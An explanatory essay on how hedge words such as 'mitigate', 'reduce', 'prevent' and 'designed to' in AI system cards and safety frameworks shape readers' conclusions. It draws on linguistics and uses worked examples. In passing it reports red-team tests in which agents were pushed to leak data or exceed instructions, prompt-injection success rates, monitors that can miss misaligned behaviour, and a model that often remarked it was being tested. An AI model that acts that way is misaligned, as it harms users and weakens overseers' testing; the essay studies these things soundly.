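# Hedge words in AI safety claims and how readers interpret them

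## Model cards, system cards and safety frameworks, and who reads them

Companies that build large AI models publish documents about the models' risks and the measures they take against them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of "dots", agents that OpenAI runs on its model GPT-6 Astra. Each dot has its own computer and browser in the cloud and follows up on a user's tasks by email, text message and Slack. Testers posed as coworkers, marketplace websites and other agents, and tried to make dots leak private data or exceed their instructions. Many of the attacks failed, but the testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and in when they asked the user for approval. OpenAI changed the rules about asking for approval and ran some of the tests again. The system card reports that "[u]pdates to our confirmation policies mitigated these issues in the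 scenarios we tested".

A reader can conclude from "mitigated" at least that there was a problem, that OpenAI changed something, and that dots did better afterwards in some of the scenarios. The reader can't tell how much better, because OpenAI retested only "selected scenarios" and doesn't say how many attacks worked before or after the change. In the next sentence, OpenAI acknowledges that known vulnerabilities remain and defends the launch by saying that the attacks typically needed a lot of setup and were often hard to reproduce. The word "mitigated" is loose enough that someone who stops reading there could think the problem was solved, while someone who distrusts companies could take it to mean almost nothing.

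### The documents

The model card is the oldest of these documents. Samadi (2026), in *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability*, traces it to 2019, when Mitchell and her co-authors proposed a short standard document to accompany a trained model. It would describe the model's intended use, how its makers evaluated it, its performance across different conditions and groups of people, and ethical considerations.

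A model does little on its own. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares it to an engine without a chassis, wheels or steering. People use a product that surrounds the model with an interface, filters, tools and monitoring, and any of these parts can create a risk or stop one. A system card covers the whole product. Meta introduced public system cards in 2022, with the ranking of Instagram's feed as an early example. For the most capable models, the system card has since become the main safety document of a release. It describes tests of what the model can do, attacks by testers, the safeguards, and the developer's reasons for releasing the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is about 210 pages long.

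Companies use different names for documents with much of the same content. Google DeepMind often calls them "model cards", as Samadi notes, and Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes". Sidhpurwala and colleagues at the software company Red Hat warn that the lack of a common structure will confuse organisations trying to compare products.

A safety framework is a standing policy that states which severe risks a developer tests for and what safeguards it then requires. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which defines "High" and "Critical" levels of dangerous capability, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy are examples. When a model reaches one of OpenAI's levels, the company must put in place safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends whether the safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI's leadership decides. GPT-6 Astra reached Critical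 for cybersecurity, which means that with the right tools it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. A framework can take effect before customers see a model. In August 2026, the month before Astra's release, OpenAI described monitoring that already covered the model's training and evaluation. Anthropic also has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which describes how it meets its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

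In a risk report, a developer argues for an overall judgement of how dangerous its models are at a given time. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers several models, some unreleased, and supports its conclusion with numbered claims. Anthropic's April *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) does the same for a single model, Claude Mythos Preview. System cards amend the latest risk report as new models come out. In its 1 September system card, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) as "low rather than very low" and referred readers to the August report for the reasons.

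Developers write all of these documents themselves, and Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in its card in-house. The part of the Astra card on safeguards against severe harm publicly summarises an internal report and omits details that could help an attacker. Outside testers also contribute, often under tight limits. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. It found little misbehaviour, but OpenAI reports that Apollo does not regard this as substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment, partly because the model's reasoning so often included remarks that it was being tested.

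A system card normally appears on the day of release, but the text can change afterwards. OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September 2026 and revised it on 9, 22 and 29 September. The first revision expanded the stated limitations of the alignment tests, adding that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The last revision added the sentence about dots. A revision may change only a word or two. Anthropic (2026) records in the change log of its card for Claude Fable 5 that on 25 June it corrected the alignment risk in the executive summary from "low" to "very low", to match the body of the card. Until then, people who read only the summary saw a higher risk rating than the body gave. In April, three days after publishing its risk update, Anthropic clarified that testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the full system.

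Readers sometimes need more than one document. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which introduced GPT-5.2, describes the company's approach to mitigation as "largely the same" as in two earlier cards, so a reader who wants to know what the safeguards are has to find those cards too.

### Safeguards, baselines and residual risk

A safeguard is any measure a developer takes to lower a risk from an AI system, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its answers, monitoring, or limiting who gets access. For example, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable has strict safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while Mythos has looser ones and is available only to users Anthropic has vetted.

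The baseline is the level of risk, or the rate of failure, without the safeguard. Residual risk is what remains once the safeguard is in place. With both figures one can work out the relative reduction:

reduction = (baseline − residual) ÷ baseline

OpenAI supplies both for the same type of safeguard as in the opening example. It placed agents in realistic workplace software, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, and counted unintended outcomes such as unauthorised purchases and leaked data. It ran the test with and without a confirmation policy, a set of rules for when an agent must stop and get the user's approval.

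| Model | Without the policy (baseline) | With the policy (residual) | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% | 57% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% | 12% |

The policy lowered the rate far more for the older GPT-5.6 models than for Astra, yet Astra has the lowest remaining rate. The size of a reduction therefore doesn't show how much risk remains. The overall figure also obscures differences between harms. Astra leaked data slightly more often with the policy (4.5%) than without it (4.3%), though a difference this small could be chance. OpenAI built the tests to be hard, so the percentages don't estimate how often things go wrong in ordinary use.

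Developers often compare a new model with the one before it. When the security firm Gray Swan tried to hijack agents with instructions hidden in outside content, making up to 15 attempts per scenario, it succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison is useful to a customer considering an upgrade, but it does not isolate the effect of any one safeguard, because the model and its training also changed.

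Developers sometimes describe residual risk in words, without numbers. OpenAI has a system for catching misaligned behaviour in customers' use of Astra, but writes that "it is still possible that the monitor may miss misaligned behavior" and that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes. Readers learn from this candid statement what kind of failure to expect, but not how often to expect it.

### Hedges

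A hedge is a word that weakens or limits a speaker's commitment. Safety documents are full of them, and they limit different things.

The hedges "may", "likely" and "unlikely" limit how certain a claim is. OpenAI considers it "likely" that any model of this type has some universal jailbreaks, meaning attacks that work on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. Readers can learn from this hedge how confident the company is, but not how bad a jailbreak would be.

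"Mitigate" and "reduce" leave only the size of an effect uncertain. A developer who writes that a filter reduced harmful answers is asserting that the filter had an effect, but not saying how large it was. The safety verbs "address", "mitigate", "reduce", "prevent" and "eliminate" all describe what a safeguard does to a risk, but each commits the developer to something different.

"Designed to" and "aims to" express intent. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1's safeguards as "designed to block" certain risky exchanges, and OpenAI writes that its cybersecurity policy "aims to prevent misuse harm". The verbs "block" and "prevent" are strong, but both statements could remain true even if the safeguards and the policy failed every day.

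One way to tell these claims apart is to ask what would prove them wrong. A measurement showing no change from the baseline would disprove "the filter reduced harmful answers". Disproving "the filter is designed to stop harmful answers" would require evidence about what the designers were trying to do. "The filter may stop harmful answers" is almost impossible to disprove.

A single claim can contain two hedges. In its numbered claims, Anthropic's *Risk Report* describes catastrophic harm from certain forms of misalignment as "likely to be mitigated" and harm through customers' use as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". "Likely" and "somewhat likely" leave open the probability that the safeguards work, and "mitigated" leaves open how much harm remains if they do. Readers have to look for both in the argument beneath each claim.

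Hedging can still be honest. If OpenAI expects some universal jailbreaks to exist, it is better to hedge than to promise to prevent them all. But a hedge may reflect careful measurement or no measurement at all, and readers can't tell which from the word alone.

### The readers

*Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviews 37 proposed formats for documenting AI and 22 papers with evidence on their use. It concludes that no single form of documentation can serve every group equally well. A dense technical report suits researchers but is too difficult for most other people, and a document that satisfies a compliance rule may be little help to someone deploying the system. Leaders inside the company may use the same material to decide whether to launch, while readers outside it have quite different decisions to make.

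For engineers deciding whether to build on a model and what protections to add, a detail can matter more than the summary. OpenAI does not apply its misalignment monitoring to Astra in Chat Completions, one of its programming interfaces. In another, the Responses API, some types of request get monitoring and alerts, but the system cannot pause the conversation automatically. An engineer who had read only that OpenAI was deploying monitoring "broadly" might pick an interface without it.

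Buyers decide whether to sign a contract, and for which uses. According to Sidhpurwala and colleagues, a system card can help them decide by showing which uses are out of scope, how reliable the system is, and which known weaknesses call for extra controls, such as a person who checks each output before anyone acts on it. A buyer who reads "mitigated" as "solved" may not assign anyone to check.

Regulators have to judge whether a developer has met its legal duties and kept to its own framework, then decide whether to ask questions or intervene. Some also enforce consumer protection law, which requires evidence for certain safety claims. Independent researchers and commentators do similar checks without the legal powers. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reviews system cards as they come out. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) examined Anthropic's newest one two days after the launch and includes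 a section headed "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2".

Journalists decide which finding to report, often within hours. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), published on the evening of the launch, reported that Astra was OpenAI's first model to cross the "critical" cybersecurity threshold. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) appeared a day later, and its headline continued "and admits it is better at hiding".

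Investors want to know whether a safety problem will reduce the company's sales, delay a product or lead to a lawsuit. Many will learn about the system card from an analyst. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (Patience, 2026), a note for the research firm Futurum, presented Astra's benchmark results alongside "a real decline" in how easily the model's reasoning can be monitored.

Ordinary users, who decide whether to trust the product with their email, money or health questions, are probably the least likely to open a system card. OpenAI published a short safety overview of Astra on the day of release, with a link to the full card, and Anthropic's launch posts serve a similar purpose. Anthropic writes in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable has strong safeguards "to guard against misuse", and that these allow it to offer the model to everyone. This explains the safeguards'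 purpose and the decision to release, but a user would have to turn to the card for evidence of how well the safeguards work. Other users will have heard only that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Astra the company's "most aligned model ever" in an interview quoted in Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*. His description ranks Astra against OpenAI's earlier models but doesn't state how much risk remains.

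## What "address", "mitigate", "reduce", "prevent" and "eliminate" each assert

Suppose a developer sends a model 1,000 harmful requests, and the model answers 200 of them. The developer adds a filter and sends the same requests again, and the model answers 20. The baseline risk, R0, is 20%, and the residual risk, R1, is 2%. Assume both figures are exact, though a real test would give only estimates. Assume also that nothing but the filter changed and that it never leads the model to answer a request it had refused before.

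Claims using the five safety verbs are true in different circumstances, though the differences are smaller than one might expect. The table shows which claims about the filter would be true if the model had answered 200, 199, 20 or 0 requests in the second test.

| Claim | What makes it true | 200 | 199 | 20 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We addressed harmful answers" | Someone worked on the problem | True | True | True | True |
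| "The filter mitigated harmful answers" (made them rarer) | R1 < R0 | False | True | True | True |
| "The filter reduced harmful answers" | R1 < R0 | False | True | True | True |
| "The filter prevented a harmful answer" | At least one answer that would have come did not | False | True | True | True |
| "The filter prevented all harmful answers" | R1 = 0 | False | False | False | True |
| "The filter eliminated harmful answers" | R1 = 0 | False | False | False | True |

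With the actual result of 20, the first four claims are true and the last two are false. The first four would also be true of a filter that stopped one answer out of 200.

### "Reduce" and "eliminate"

A developer who writes "reduced" asserts that R1 is below R0 and that the safeguard is the reason, but not that R1 is low. *The composition of incremental change*, by the linguist Kennedy, explains why, using verbs such as "widen" and "lengthen". These verbs measure the difference between the start and end of a change, much as a comparative like "wider" does. A canyon that widened by 30 kilometres may still be narrow for a canyon. Kennedy also points out that it sounds wrong to say a canyon is widening but hasn't widened, which suggests that even a small change is enough. By the same reasoning, a fall from 200 harmful answers to 199 is a reduction.

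Adding a number helps, but it matters which number. The filter in the example cut harmful answers by 90% ((200 − 20) ÷ 200 = 0.9). A paper could describe the same result as "the model still answers one harmful request in fifty" (20 ÷ 1,000 = 1/50) or "the model now refuses 98% of harmful requests, up from 80%". A reader who sees only the 90% figure will probably be more impressed than one who sees only the one-in-fifty figure.

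Neither of the first two sentences is enough on its own. A 90% cut could also be a fall from 900 answers to 90, or from 10 to 1. "One in fifty" would also be true of a model that never had a filter and had always answered 20 of the requests. A reader needs R0 and R1, or one of them and the reduction. It also helps to know how many such requests to expect. If users sent a million and the rate held, the model would answer 20,000.

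"Eliminate" requires R1 to be zero, so a single remaining answer makes it false. Developers can still use the verb truthfully by narrowing its object. Suppose 50 of the original 200 answers were about weapons and all 20 remaining answers are about hacking. The developer could then write that the filter eliminated harmful answers about weapons in this test. A reader who forgets "about weapons in this test" will remember only that the filter eliminated harmful answers, which is false.

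### "Prevent"

"Prevent" makes a strong claim when it describes a single event. *The Logic of English Predicate Complement Constructions* (Karttunen, 1971) puts it in a class of verbs that commit the speaker to something not having happened. A speaker who says "John prevented Mary from leaving" can't add "but she left anyway" without self-contradiction. Likewise, if a filter prevented the model from answering a request, the model did not answer it.

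"Prevent" normally applies only to something that would, or at least might, have happened otherwise. On this reading the filter prevented only 180 harmful answers, because the model already refused 800 of the requests by itself. If the filter screens requests before they reach the model, the developer might report that it "blocked 980 harmful requests". That count could be accurate, but it is more than five times the number of harmful answers the filter prevented.

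"Prevent" is ambiguous when it describes a whole class of events, as in "The filter prevents harmful answers." If the filter stopped 180 of 200 harmful answers, the sentence is true for readers who take it to mean that the filter stops some or most of them, but false for readers who take it to mean that the filter stops all of them.

In ordinary English, "prevent" can mean stopping some cases or stopping all of them. People say that vaccines prevent disease, knowing that some vaccinated people fall ill. But if someone says that a lock prevents a door from opening, one opening shows that the lock is faulty. Similarly, the claim that a filter prevents harmful answers could mean that it stops some of them, which is as weak as "reduce", or all of them, which is as strong as "eliminate".

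### "Mitigate" and "address"

To mitigate something is to make it less bad, and a risk can become less bad in more than one way. It is common to measure risk as likelihood multiplied by severity:

risk = likelihood × severity

A safeguard can lower the likelihood of harm, as the filter does by cutting the number of harmful answers, or it can lower the severity. A different filter might let all 200 answers through but delete the quantities and temperatures from every recipe. The number of harmful answers would stay the same, but the developer could truthfully say that the filter mitigated the risk, since each answer would be less useful to an attacker.

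The number of harmful answers can also fall much more than the total harm. Suppose 180 of the original harmful answers did one unit of harm each and the other 20 did 100 units each, for a total of 2,180. If the filter stops only the 180 minor ones, the number of harmful answers falls by 90% but total harm falls by about 8%. A developer could call either result "mitigation", and a reader who sees only that word can't tell which one the developer means.

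In its weakest sense, "mitigate" describes an effort, and this is clearest with the noun. Developers call filters, monitoring and refusal training "mitigations" because of their purpose, so a filter is still a mitigation in this sense even if the model goes on answering 200 harmful requests. "We have put mitigations in place" therefore asserts less than "we have mitigated the risk", although the two look like paraphrases.

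"Address" means only that someone worked on a problem or discussed it, as in "we address this risk in section 4". It is therefore not contradictory to write "We addressed harmful answers, but the model still gives just as many". The verb resembles "make an effort to", which Karttunen (2012), in *Simple and Phrasal Implicatives*, treats as leaving the outcome open, since "[a]ttempts and efforts can fail". Many people would still take "the issue has been addressed" to mean that someone has fixed it, but that inference goes beyond the literal meaning.

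### Why "reduce" suggests that some risk remains

In the last column of the table, where no harmful answers are left, "reduced" is still true, since zero is less than 200. But a reader would be surprised to learn that a developer had used "reduced" for that result.

Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975) gave the standard explanation. Grice separated what a speaker says from what the speaker implicates, which a listener can work out by assuming that the speaker is cooperating. Cooperative speakers roughly follow maxims of Quantity, Quality and Relation. They make their contribution "as informative as is required" (Quantity), don't say anything they believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for (Quality), and stay relevant (Relation).

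Verbuk (2011), in *Acquisition of Scalar Implicatures*, credits the linguist Laurence Horn's 1972 work with introducing scalar implicature, the inference a listener draws when a speaker picks the weaker of two words that differ in strength. Horn's later handout, *Some reflections on scalar strength* (2021), includes the examples "some, many, most, all" and "warm, hot, boiling". On scales like these, the stronger word means the same as the weaker one "only more so". If all the guests left, then some did, but a speaker who says that some left suggests that others stayed.

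"Reduce" and "eliminate" fit this pattern. Eliminating a risk that was above zero always reduces it, and reducing it need not eliminate it. *Scales and scalarity* lists a close everyday relative, "cut down" and "quit". A reader of "the filter reduced harmful answers" can reason as follows:

1. The developer wrote "reduced". "Eliminated" would have taken no more space and told readers more.
2. Readers of a safety document want to know whether any risk remains, and the developer knows this.
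3. A cooperative developer who was in a position to write "eliminated" would have done so.
4. So the developer either believes that some harmful answers remain or lacks the evidence to rule them out.

The fourth step leaves open whether the developer knows that some risk remains or doesn't know whether any does, and many readers will jump to the first. Grice illustrates the second with a traveller who asks where a friend lives and is told "Somewhere in the South of France". The traveller should conclude that the speaker doesn't know which town. Verbuk's general rule is equally cautious, saying that a speaker who uses the weaker word implicates not knowing whether a stronger one holds. To conclude that "some risk remains", a reader has to assume that the developer knows whether it does. A developer who saw no harmful answers in 1,000 attempts might still write "reduced", because the next attempt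 could produce one.

An implicature is not part of what the writer asserts, and the writer can withdraw it. "The filter reduced harmful answers, and in our test it eliminated them" is consistent. As Grice notes, what someone says can be true while what they implicate is false. For example, if a developer says it "addressed" a problem that it worked on without improving anything, the statement is true, but a reader who infers an improvement is wrong.

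Omitting information can also create an implicature. In a well-known example from Grice, a teacher writes a reference for a student applying for a philosophy job. The teacher praises the student's English and attendance but doesn't mention the student's ability in philosophy. Since the teacher must know how good the student is, and knows that the employer wants this information, the employer can infer that the student is no good at philosophy. A reader might draw a similar inference from a system card that describes at length how a company built a filter but never mentions how often the filter fails.

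That inference is riskier with a company than with the teacher. The company may not have measured the failure rate, or it may be withholding the figure because publishing it would help attackers. Grice allows for speakers who openly decline to cooperate on some point, as when someone says "my lips are sealed". If a developer says it left out details for security reasons, readers can't conclude much from a missing number.

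The reasoning also depends on good faith. Grice recognises that a speaker may quietly break a maxim and mislead people. A company that wants to sell a model shares only some of its readers' aims, so a sceptical reader may doubt that it would always choose the most informative word.

Even when a writer is cooperative, "reduce" may only weakly imply "not eliminate". Van Tiel's *Scalar diversity* describes experiments in which people drew scalar inferences much more often from quantifiers and modals than from adjectives and verbs, although some verbs did prompt them. A developer who wants readers to know that some risk remains would do better to write "reduced but did not eliminate".

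### Why readers may infer too much

Readers often take "addressed" to mean "fixed", which is a stronger claim, probably because they expect what a writer says to be relevant, as one of Grice's maxims requires. Suppose a driver says "I am out of petrol", and a passer-by replies "There is a garage round the corner". The reply would be irrelevant if the passer-by thought the garage was shut, so the driver infers that it is, or at least may be, open. Similarly, when a system card describes the risk of harmful answers and then says "We have added a filter", readers infer that the filter works, because mentioning it there would be odd if it didn't.

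By the maxim of Quantity, a weak verb therefore suggests that the safeguard falls short of complete success, but by the maxim of Relation, mentioning the safeguard at all suggests that it does some good. A reader who draws both inferences will conclude that the filter works to some extent, which is correct for any result in the example between 1 and 199.

Readers also tend to treat general statements as if they had no exceptions. Just as someone would reasonably take "the shop closes at six" to mean every day, they may take "the filter blocks harmful requests" to mean every harmful request. If the writer meant "usually", readers can't tell from the sentence.

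With some verbs, listeners assume by default that the action reached its endpoint. Kennedy observes that people who hear "the sink emptied" take the sink to be empty, even though one can also say that it emptied for 15 seconds before someone closed the drain. "We removed hazardous material from the training data" probably works similarly. Many readers will assume that none is left, but the developer may have removed only what a search could find.

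Karttunen's 1971 paper discusses a further group of cases as "invited inferences", a term from the linguists Michael Geis and Arnold Zwicky. On hearing "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you five dollars", most people infer that they will get the money only if they mow the lawn, though the speaker hasn't said so. Similarly, most people who hear that John was able to leave early assume that he did, but the speaker could add, without contradiction, that John chose to stay.

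Safety claims such as "our monitor can detect data theft" and "our monitor is able to stop an agent" describe abilities, but not how often the monitor succeeds. "The filter can block harmful requests" would be true even if the filter had blocked just one.

Invited inferences can also make a developer look worse. Someone who reads that a monitor "did not prevent the agent from sending the email" will assume that the agent sent it. But the statement would still be true if the agent had failed to send it for some other reason. In Karttunen's example, a man's wooden leg didn't keep him from dancing with Mary, but her husband did.

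### What modifiers take away

"Helps" removes the claim that the safeguard produces the result by itself. If the developer had also retrained the model, and the retraining accounted for 179 of the 180 missing answers and the filter for one, the filter would still have helped. A sentence about one past event still implies that the outcome was prevented, since if a guard helped prevent a burglary, there was no burglary. In a general statement, "helps" also removes the claim that the outcome never occurs. Streetlights can help prevent accidents on a road that has accidents every week, and "the filter helps prevent harmful answers" is compatible with any R1 below R0.

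In everyday use, "significantly" rules out a trivial reduction but sets no threshold. Nearly everyone would accept that a fall from 200 answers to 20 is significant, but people could reasonably disagree about a fall from 200 to 150. In statistics, a significant difference is one that chance alone would rarely produce, and in a large enough test even a fall from 20% to 19.9% can qualify. A reader who expects the everyday meaning may picture a much larger effect than the developer measured.

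"Sufficiently reduced" means that the residual risk is at or below a threshold (R1 ≤ T). In the example, the filter is sufficient if T is 5% but not if T is 1%. When a developer publishes T, "sufficiently reduced" is a more useful claim than "reduced" because it puts an upper limit on the remaining risk. Without T, readers learn only that whoever made the judgement found R1 acceptable. OpenAI's commitment to "sufficiently minimize" severe risks is harder to interpret. Minimising a risk means making it as small as possible, which could still leave a large risk if the available safeguards are poor. Adding "sufficiently" presumably means that the risk must become small enough, so this commitment also depends on a threshold.

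"Robust" describes how well a safeguard holds up when conditions change. The developer could test this by rewording the 1,000 requests, translating them or splitting each into several innocent-looking parts. If the model then answered 150 of them, the filter would not be robust to those changes, even though it reduced harmful answers by 90% in the original test. Writers need to specify what a safeguard is robust to, and often don't. The word also leaves R1 open, because a filter that stops 10% of harmful answers under every condition is robust in a sense, but few people would want to rely on it.

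A writer who says that a filter "nearly" or "almost" eliminated harmful answers is admitting that some risk remains. Readers differ on how much risk these words allow. Some would accept them for 20 harmful answers in 1,000, and others would want closer to one or two.

### "Designed to prevent"

Intent phrases such as "designed to" weaken a claim the most, because they commit the developer only to a purpose. Karttunen (2012) notes that purpose clauses are "non-committal as to whether the intended purpose was achieved". "The filter is designed to prevent harmful answers" would be true even if the developer had never switched the filter on.

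*Scales and scalarity* lists "try" and "succeed" as a pair of weaker and stronger verbs, and "is designed to prevent" is similarly weaker than "prevents". The maxim of Quantity suggests that a developer who writes that a filter "is designed to prevent" something, rather than that it "prevents" it, either knows of failures or isn't sure that there are none. The maxim of Relation suggests instead that the filter works, since there would otherwise be little point in mentioning its design.

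Word order matters too. Karttunen's 1971 paper contrasts two sentences about a dog. A speaker who says that Bill made sure the dog got no opportunity to escape is committed to the dog's not having escaped. A speaker who says that Bill had an opportunity to make sure the dog didn't escape leaves open whether it did, because Bill may not have taken the opportunity. The two sentences use almost the same words, but in the second the non-committal phrase "had an opportunity" comes first and governs the rest.

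"Designed to" also makes whatever follows a statement of intent, even if it includes a strong verb or adverb. A filter "designed to completely eliminate harmful answers" may not have reduced them at all.

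## How AI developers use these words

To judge a claim about a safeguard, a reader needs to know what the safeguard had to achieve and what evidence shows that it did. System cards rarely present the two together. *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models* (Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues) tries to reconstruct both for OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5.

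Two annotators, one with a background in AI safety and the other in machine learning, searched the card for claims, counting any statement about what the model could or couldn't do, or about a threat that OpenAI had mitigated. In one example, the threat is that the model leaks personal information, the mitigation is better data filtering, and the outcome is better performance than earlier models. The annotators and a third expert then identified the requirement each claim seemed to address.

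Seventy-four claims were traced to 22 requirements, all implicit. Of these claims, 29 bear on chemical and biological weapons and only one on fairness, for which OpenAI reports the results of a benchmark without defining "fair". About half the evidence on weapons comes from safeguards, so a reader's confidence in the weapons claims depends heavily on how well those safeguards work.

For nine of the 22 requirements, GPT-5 only has to do better than earlier models, or no worse. For example, it should make things up less often and resist jailbreaks at least as well. Like "reduce", such a requirement leaves open whether the risk is now low.

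The researchers reconstructed the requirements from a single card and did not interview its writers. One requirement, that GPT-5 "maximize its self-improvement capabilities within a defined scope", looks like a mistake, because OpenAI's safety framework treats self-improvement as a danger. It may just be a slip, but it also suggests that even specialists can badly misread a claim when they have to guess its purpose.

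### The figures behind the verbs

Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, compared eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to see whether an outsider could follow each developer's reasoning from the test to the threshold, the safeguard, the remaining risk and the decision to release. The comparison is one person's close reading, without scores, so it is better evidence of what developers do than of how often they do it.

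Claims that match the five safety verbs come with very different amounts of evidence.

**Address.** In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI says it is continuing to research signs that users are becoming emotionally dependent on the model, which amounts to claiming that it is addressing the problem. Khuu and colleagues found nothing in the card that directly supports this claim. No figure could support it, because OpenAI reports only that work is under way.

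**Mitigate.** OpenAI published no attack counts with its claim that new confirmation policies "mitigated these issues" in dots.

**Reduce.** Before adding safeguards to its model Muse Spark, Meta judged that the model had probably reached a high-risk category in chemistry and biology. Meta's report then concludes that several layers of safeguards reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Samadi rates this report among the strongest of the eight reports because it separates the model's dangers from those of the finished product. Meta also publishes scores with confidence intervals. But "acceptable" is Meta's judgement, and outsiders can't reproduce it from what Meta has published.

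OpenAI has used "prevent" to describe both goals and results. In the Astra card, it says its cybersecurity policy "aims to prevent misuse harm", which commits it only to a purpose. In the older GPT-4 card, OpenAI claimed that its measures did prevent certain misuses, and added that the measures were limited and sometimes brittle. This is a claim about results, but "certain" doesn't specify which misuses or how many.

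**Eliminate** is a verb developers have good reason to avoid. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company expects to keep meeting its standard for chemical and biological weapons but "cannot make guarantees", because attackers keep adapting. Given that caveat, the company could hardly claim to have eliminated the risk.

Developers can attach figures to such claims when they have run the right test, as OpenAI did with its before-and-after rates for its confirmation policy in workplace software. But a figure or label can mislead if it appears without context. OpenAI rated GPT-4o's overall risk as "medium" because that was its highest score in any category, for persuasion. Samadi points out that readers may remember the label and forget the tests behind it.

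Hedges can be informative when developers also say what they did because of the uncertainty. Anthropic wrote that it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the company's threshold for help with weapons, so it released the model with the stricter safeguards that the threshold required.

### Mitigation as a process

Outside their system cards, developers often describe safety as something they are continually working on. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) examined 75 documents, 25 each from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They used critical discourse analysis, which looks at how language presents power and responsibility. They found the documents by searching each site for seven words, including "safety", "trust" and "mitigation". The sample contained 38 updates, 28 opinion pieces and 9 help or research documents.

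In these texts, the companies present safety as a cycle of anticipating harms, testing models, restricting some uses and collecting feedback. Mitigation in this sense never finishes, which is realistic because new attacks keep appearing. But it also means readers have no point at which to ask whether the mitigation worked. OpenAI's "we work to ensure safety is built into our system" commits the company only to an effort, much like "designed to prevent".

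De and colleagues also found that the companies spread responsibility widely, among themselves, users, governments and civil society, but left unclear who would be accountable for actual harm. This finding depends on interpretation, and other readers might see ordinary corporate modesty in the same sentences. The results also depend on the sample, which the researchers collected by July 2025 and which consists mostly of blog posts and opinion pieces. "Mitigation" was one of the search terms, so it would be expected to appear in the results.

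OpenAI's more recent language is similar. The headings of *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describe how the company will "contain models in sandboxed environments", "closely monitor behavior" and "protect against misuse and misalignment at scale". Headings normally name activities, so these aren't evasive, but readers have to look elsewhere to find out how often containment works.

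### What counts as safe enough to release

A developer's safety framework should specify how much residual risk the developer will accept. The table gives the words four developers use. Anthropic's come from its policy. The other developers' words include quotations found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) and *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how frameworks change.

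| Framework | Words for "safe enough" | What stands behind them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Risks "justified by their corresponding benefits"; a "strong argument" that users won't become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe | Anthropic's judgement, argued in a risk report that it aims to have outsiders review |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | A judgement by OpenAI's leadership, normally with advice from an internal group |
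| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | Risk assessed "holistically", balancing "safety with innovation" | A judgement by an "appropriate governance function" |
| Meta, version 2 (April 2026) | Safeguards "sufficiently robust" to bring risk down to "moderate or lower levels" | Tests of the model and its safeguards, then a judgement of whether the evidence is "strong" |

All four developers test their models, but each relies on judgement for the final step. None of the quoted phrases contains a number. In the terms used earlier for "sufficiently reduced", the developers promise that residual risk will be below a threshold but do not publish the threshold.

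Unusually, the "strong argument" wording in Anthropic's row comes from its recommendations for the whole industry. The company expects to meet some of these recommendations itself, including the one on basic chemical and biological weapons, but writes that it can't commit to following them all regardless of what its competitors do. Earlier versions of its policy were firmer. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the first version set out the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, and Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time.

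The frameworks do use numbers, but mostly to describe dangers. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't state what probability of such harm it would accept. It also sets a numerical threshold for self-improvement, which a model reaches when it helps produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024. Anthropic sets a comparable threshold at double the normal rate of AI progress. These figures help a reader tell when a model has become dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, but not whether the safeguards are good enough.

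Anthropic comes closest to a measurable standard for a safeguard when it promises that its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous content, will be "at least as robust" as its first Constitutional Classifiers. Someone could test this by running the same attacks against both, but the standard is still relative to an earlier product, like many of the implicit requirements in the GPT-5 card.

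Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI looked for measurable standards more systematically. They scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria and supported each score with quotations and reasons. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. No company set a measurable threshold for its safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Many companies used undefined phrases such as "meaningful uplift" to describe when a model becomes dangerous.

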